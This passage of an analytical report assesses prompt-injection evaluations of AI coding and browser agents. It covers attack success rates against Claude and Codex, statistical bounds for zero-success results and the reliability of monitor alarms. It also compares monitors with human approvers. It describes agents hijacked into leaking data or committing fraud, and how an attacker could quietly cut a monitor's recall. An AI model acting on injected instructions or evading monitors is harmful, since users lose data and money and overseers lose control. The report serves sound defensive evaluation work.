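Opus 5's rate was 47 times as high against the stronger attacker as against the older one. Fable 5.1 did worst of the three agents against the older attacker but best against the stronger one. A buyer who had only the results against the older attacker would have misjudged both the size of the risk and which agent was safest.

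The probe's benefit also depended on the agent. It prevented about 80 per cent of the stronger attacker's successes against Opus 5 but only about 19 per cent against Sonnet 5.

Anthropic considers the stronger test harsher than real life because the attacker trained on the same tasks it was tested on. Real attackers usually don't know the exact set-up, and repeated attempts make them more likely to be detected. The older test was lenient in another respect, because Gray Swan trained that attacker against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged, so it could not adapt to the newer ones.

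Other safety features can change the result. Anthropic passes some requests that resemble cyberattacks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 (July 2026) reported that the older attacker succeeded in 0.56 per cent of attempts without the probe. The September card, whose tests included this switch, reported 2.68 per cent, with Opus 4.8 answering 57 per cent of the requests. None of Sonnet 5's requests were passed on, and its results barely changed. The feature was meant to prevent misuse but apparently made the agent easier to hijack, which a test of Opus 5 alone would have missed.

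### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

Gray Swan's coding tests included the probe but not the classifier that judges actions in auto mode. To test the two together, Anthropic commissioned an evaluation from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each on the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on July 17, 2026. Anthropic had no access to the scenarios beforehand. An attack counted as successful if it led to an irreversible action that could harm the user, such as leaking private data or committing financial fraud.

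| System | Success rate with safeguards off | Success rate with the monitor on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The zero is weak evidence that auto mode works, because the Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks without it. Their average attack success rate of 0.09 per cent is about two successes in 2,160 runs. Even if auto mode had no effect, a repeat of those runs would produce no successes about one time in seven.

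Anthropic advises treating the results as a measure of "the underlying model". Trajectory Labs used its own software to connect both agents to a browser, so the test did not include the safeguards in the two companies' browser extensions.

The evaluation gives better evidence that Codex's safeguards reduce successful attacks. Attacks succeeded in 137 of 720 runs with full access and 42 of 720 with Auto-review, a fall of 69 per cent. But full access also removes Codex's sandbox, so the reviewer may not account for the whole fall.

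Anthropic paid for the evaluation and published the results when it announced that auto mode would become the default, so it had an interest in a favourable comparison. Some design choices are evidence against deliberate bias. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its highest reasoning setting, while the Claude models ran at "high". Trajectory Labs had also tuned the attacks on a Claude model, Opus 4.7, which should, if anything, have made them more effective against other Claude models.

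Gray Swan's benchmark, a less one-sided source, supports the same conclusion. It grew out of the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, whose co-authors include staff from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. In the July system card, single attempts from this benchmark succeeded 3.1 per cent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.2 per cent against Opus 5.

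The zero result is also weaker evidence because the attacks were tuned on Opus 4.7. Attacks usually work best on the model they were made for, which is why Anthropic leaves models targeted in Gray Swan's recent competitions out of its benchmark comparisons. Attacks tuned on Opus 5 with auto mode running would therefore probably have succeeded more often. Anthropic doesn't report how often the attacks worked on Opus 4.7, which would have helped readers judge their strength. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review, so the 5.83 per cent figure applies to an old version.

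Anthropic's browser tests are stronger evidence for auto mode, because auto mode had more attacks to stop in them. In July, without safeguards, 31.5 per cent of attempts to attack Opus 4.8 in 129 web environments succeeded, or about 400. With auto mode, only one did. In the September version of the test, the only success against auto mode came after Fable 5 had handed the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic developed the September attacks on Opus 4.7 and then applied them to the other models, so they did not adapt to auto mode either.

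### What zero successes rule out

A system that blocks every attack in a test may still have a success rate above zero. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the highest rate at which a run of n failures would still happen 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

The bound would be about 0.4 per cent if all 720 runs of a Claude model were independent. But the ten runs of each scenario are very similar, and an attack that fails once may fail every time for the same reason. If only the 72 scenarios were independent, the bound would be about 4 per cent.

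Other results suggest that the 720 runs were far from independent. Gray Swan's attacker succeeded in five of 2,800 attempts against Opus 5 agents that operate a screen, and all five successes were in the same scenario out of 14. If the scenarios had been equally difficult and the successes independent, the chance of this would have been about 1 in 38,000. The 42 successes against Codex could have come from as few as five of the 72 scenarios or as many as 42.

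More attempts lower the upper bound on the attack success rate, but they don't make the attacks more varied or skilful. Willison describes a public challenge in which people made about 6,000 attempts by email to extract a secret from an assistant built on Claude Opus 4.6. None succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the upper bound would be 0.05 per cent. Willison took the result as a sign that training models against injection is working, but not as a guarantee against a more sophisticated attacker.

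Both bounds for the Trajectory Labs test cover only attacks like the ones it used. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a different kind of attack on August 26, 2026. Crosley says the attack's three versions succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode in three, three and four out of five runs.

Rehberger didn't present these figures as a general rate, and five runs are too few to estimate one. Three successes in five are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent, though even 15 per cent is well above the 4 per cent bound. The two results don't contradict each other, because the 4 per cent bound is for an average over 72 chosen scenarios, while Rehberger's result is for one attack that someone went looking for. This report's definition of a trustworthy monitor depends on the second kind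 of result.

### How repeated attempts add up

The formula for a thief who sends many fake bills works for any series of independent attempts. If each of k attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The table shows this chance for the two bounds and for the rate measured for Codex.

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | At least one success in 100 attempts |
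|---|---|---|
| 0.4%, the bound if all 720 runs are independent | 4% | 33% |
| 4%, the bound if only the 72 scenarios are | 34% | 98% |
| 5.83%, measured for GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review | 45% | 99.8% |

The first two rows are worst cases that the test failed to rule out, not estimates of auto mode's real rate. The choice between 0.4 and 4 per cent matters because a thief who sends the bookkeeper ten fake bills will probably get nothing at the lower rate, but at the higher rate has a one in three chance of getting at least one paid.

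Gray Swan's benchmark can be used to check the formula because it reports success rates after one attempt and after 15. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate was 3.1 per cent per attempt, from which the formula predicts a 38 per cent chance of success within 15 attempts. The actual figure was 20.0 per cent.

The formula's prediction was too high because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an attack works 31 per cent of the time on 10 tasks out of 100 and never on the other 90. The average is again 3.1 per cent. After 15 attempts at each task, the attacker will almost certainly have succeeded on all 10 vulnerable tasks, but the share of tasks successfully attacked cannot exceed 10 per cent.

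Results for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 show the same effect more strongly. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt against the model in a graphical environment succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time without safeguards. The formula predicts a 95 per cent chance of success within 15 attempts, but the measured rate was only 78.6 per cent after 200. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1 per cent. In a coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards, so a buyer would have formed opposite impressions of the model from the two environments.

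The formula can also underestimate an attacker's success, because an adaptive attacker learns from each failure. A firm therefore needs to know both the success rate per attempt and how many tasks an attacker eventually succeeded on.

### How many alarms are real

When hostile actions are rare, most of a monitor's alarms can be false, as they were in Khodayari and colleagues' web search. If h is the share of actions that are hostile, r is the monitor's recall and f is its false-positive rate, then

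share of alarms that are real = (h × r) ÷ [h × r + (1 − h) × f]

In Anthropic's tests from March 2026, auto mode had a false-positive rate of 0.4 per cent on real actions and caught 94.3 per cent of synthetic data leaks. If those rates held and one action in 10,000 were hostile, then in a million actions the monitor would block about 94 of the 100 hostile ones and about 4,000 harmless ones. About one in 43 blocked actions would be hostile.

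Catching every hostile action would raise that share only to 2.4 per cent. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01 per cent. By the same calculation as for zero successes, showing that a monitor had reached that rate would take about 30,000 independent harmless actions with no false alarms.

False alarms matter less when software handles them. In auto mode, a blocked agent usually looks for another way to do the task, so most of the 4,000 false alarms would cause only a short delay. They would be a serious problem if a person had to investigate each one.

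The number of alarms is also a poor sign of whether someone is defeating the monitor. Suppose an attacker finds a method that cuts the monitor's recall from 94 to 10 per cent. The number of alarms would fall from about 4,094 to 4,010, which the operator could easily mistake for ordinary variation. The operator would much more easily notice an attacker who instead sent far more attacks of a familiar kind. If one action in 100 were hostile, about 70 per cent of the alarms would be real.

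### People as the alternative

The usual alternative to a monitor is to ask a person to approve each action. Anthropic's August 2026 post describes a study of how well that works. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

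The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6 per cent), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). Anthropic's figures are enough to calculate how often the two agreed.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed, an even smaller share than they caught of dangerous commands in general. Adding their refusals to auto mode's would have raised the share caught only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

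Repetition seems to explain part of the testers' poor performance. They refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39 per cent of the plans it shows them, which suggests that they pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones.

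The study's comparison of testers with auto mode is weakened by the fact that the testers had no projects of their own at risk, and might have been more careful if they had. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode refused in the study, so the comparison covers only one kind of error.

Data from real use suggest the same conclusion but have a different weakness. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Users also chose their mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

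These results are good evidence for using a monitor instead of a person who has to approve every action. Willison agrees but points out that auto mode still missed 11 per cent. The study also doesn't measure resistance to manipulation, because the dangerous commands were meant to be obvious and nobody had written them to mislead auto mode or revised them after a block.

### What a convincing test would disclose

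A success rate alone is not enough to judge whether a monitor would withstand an adaptive attacker. The table checks Anthropic's account of the Trajectory Labs evaluation against the main requirements for judging this.

| What to disclose | Why it matters | What Anthropic disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid and who published the results | A sponsor may publish only favourable tests | Anthropic did both |
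| Exact versions and settings | An update can change the result | Both products' versions and the models' reasoning settings |
| What the attackers knew and what they tuned the attacks on | Attacks made for another target may be weaker | Tuning on Opus 4.7, but not the success rate there |
| How many attempts they had and how many scenarios they beat | Successes may cluster in a few scenarios | Ten runs of each scenario, but not how many scenarios the attacks on Codex beat |
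| Results with only the monitor switched off | The agent may resist the attacks by itself | Results without safeguards, but for Codex the sandbox was off too |
| False positives on ordinary work in the same set-up | A monitor can stop attacks by blocking nearly everything | No figure |
| How the testers counted refusals, timeouts and switches to another model | Each can make a system look safer or weaker than it is | No explanation |

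The third row matters most for trust. In a convincing test, skilled people and automated attackers would study the complete system, including the monitor, and revise their attacks against it. The testers would also report when the attackers stopped and how much they had spent, so that a firm could compare that effort with what a thief might gain.

Testers can disclose all this without publishing the attacks. Keeping the attacks private stops other attackers from copying them and developers from training a monitor on the test. But outsiders then cannot repeat the test, so they have to trust whoever ran it.
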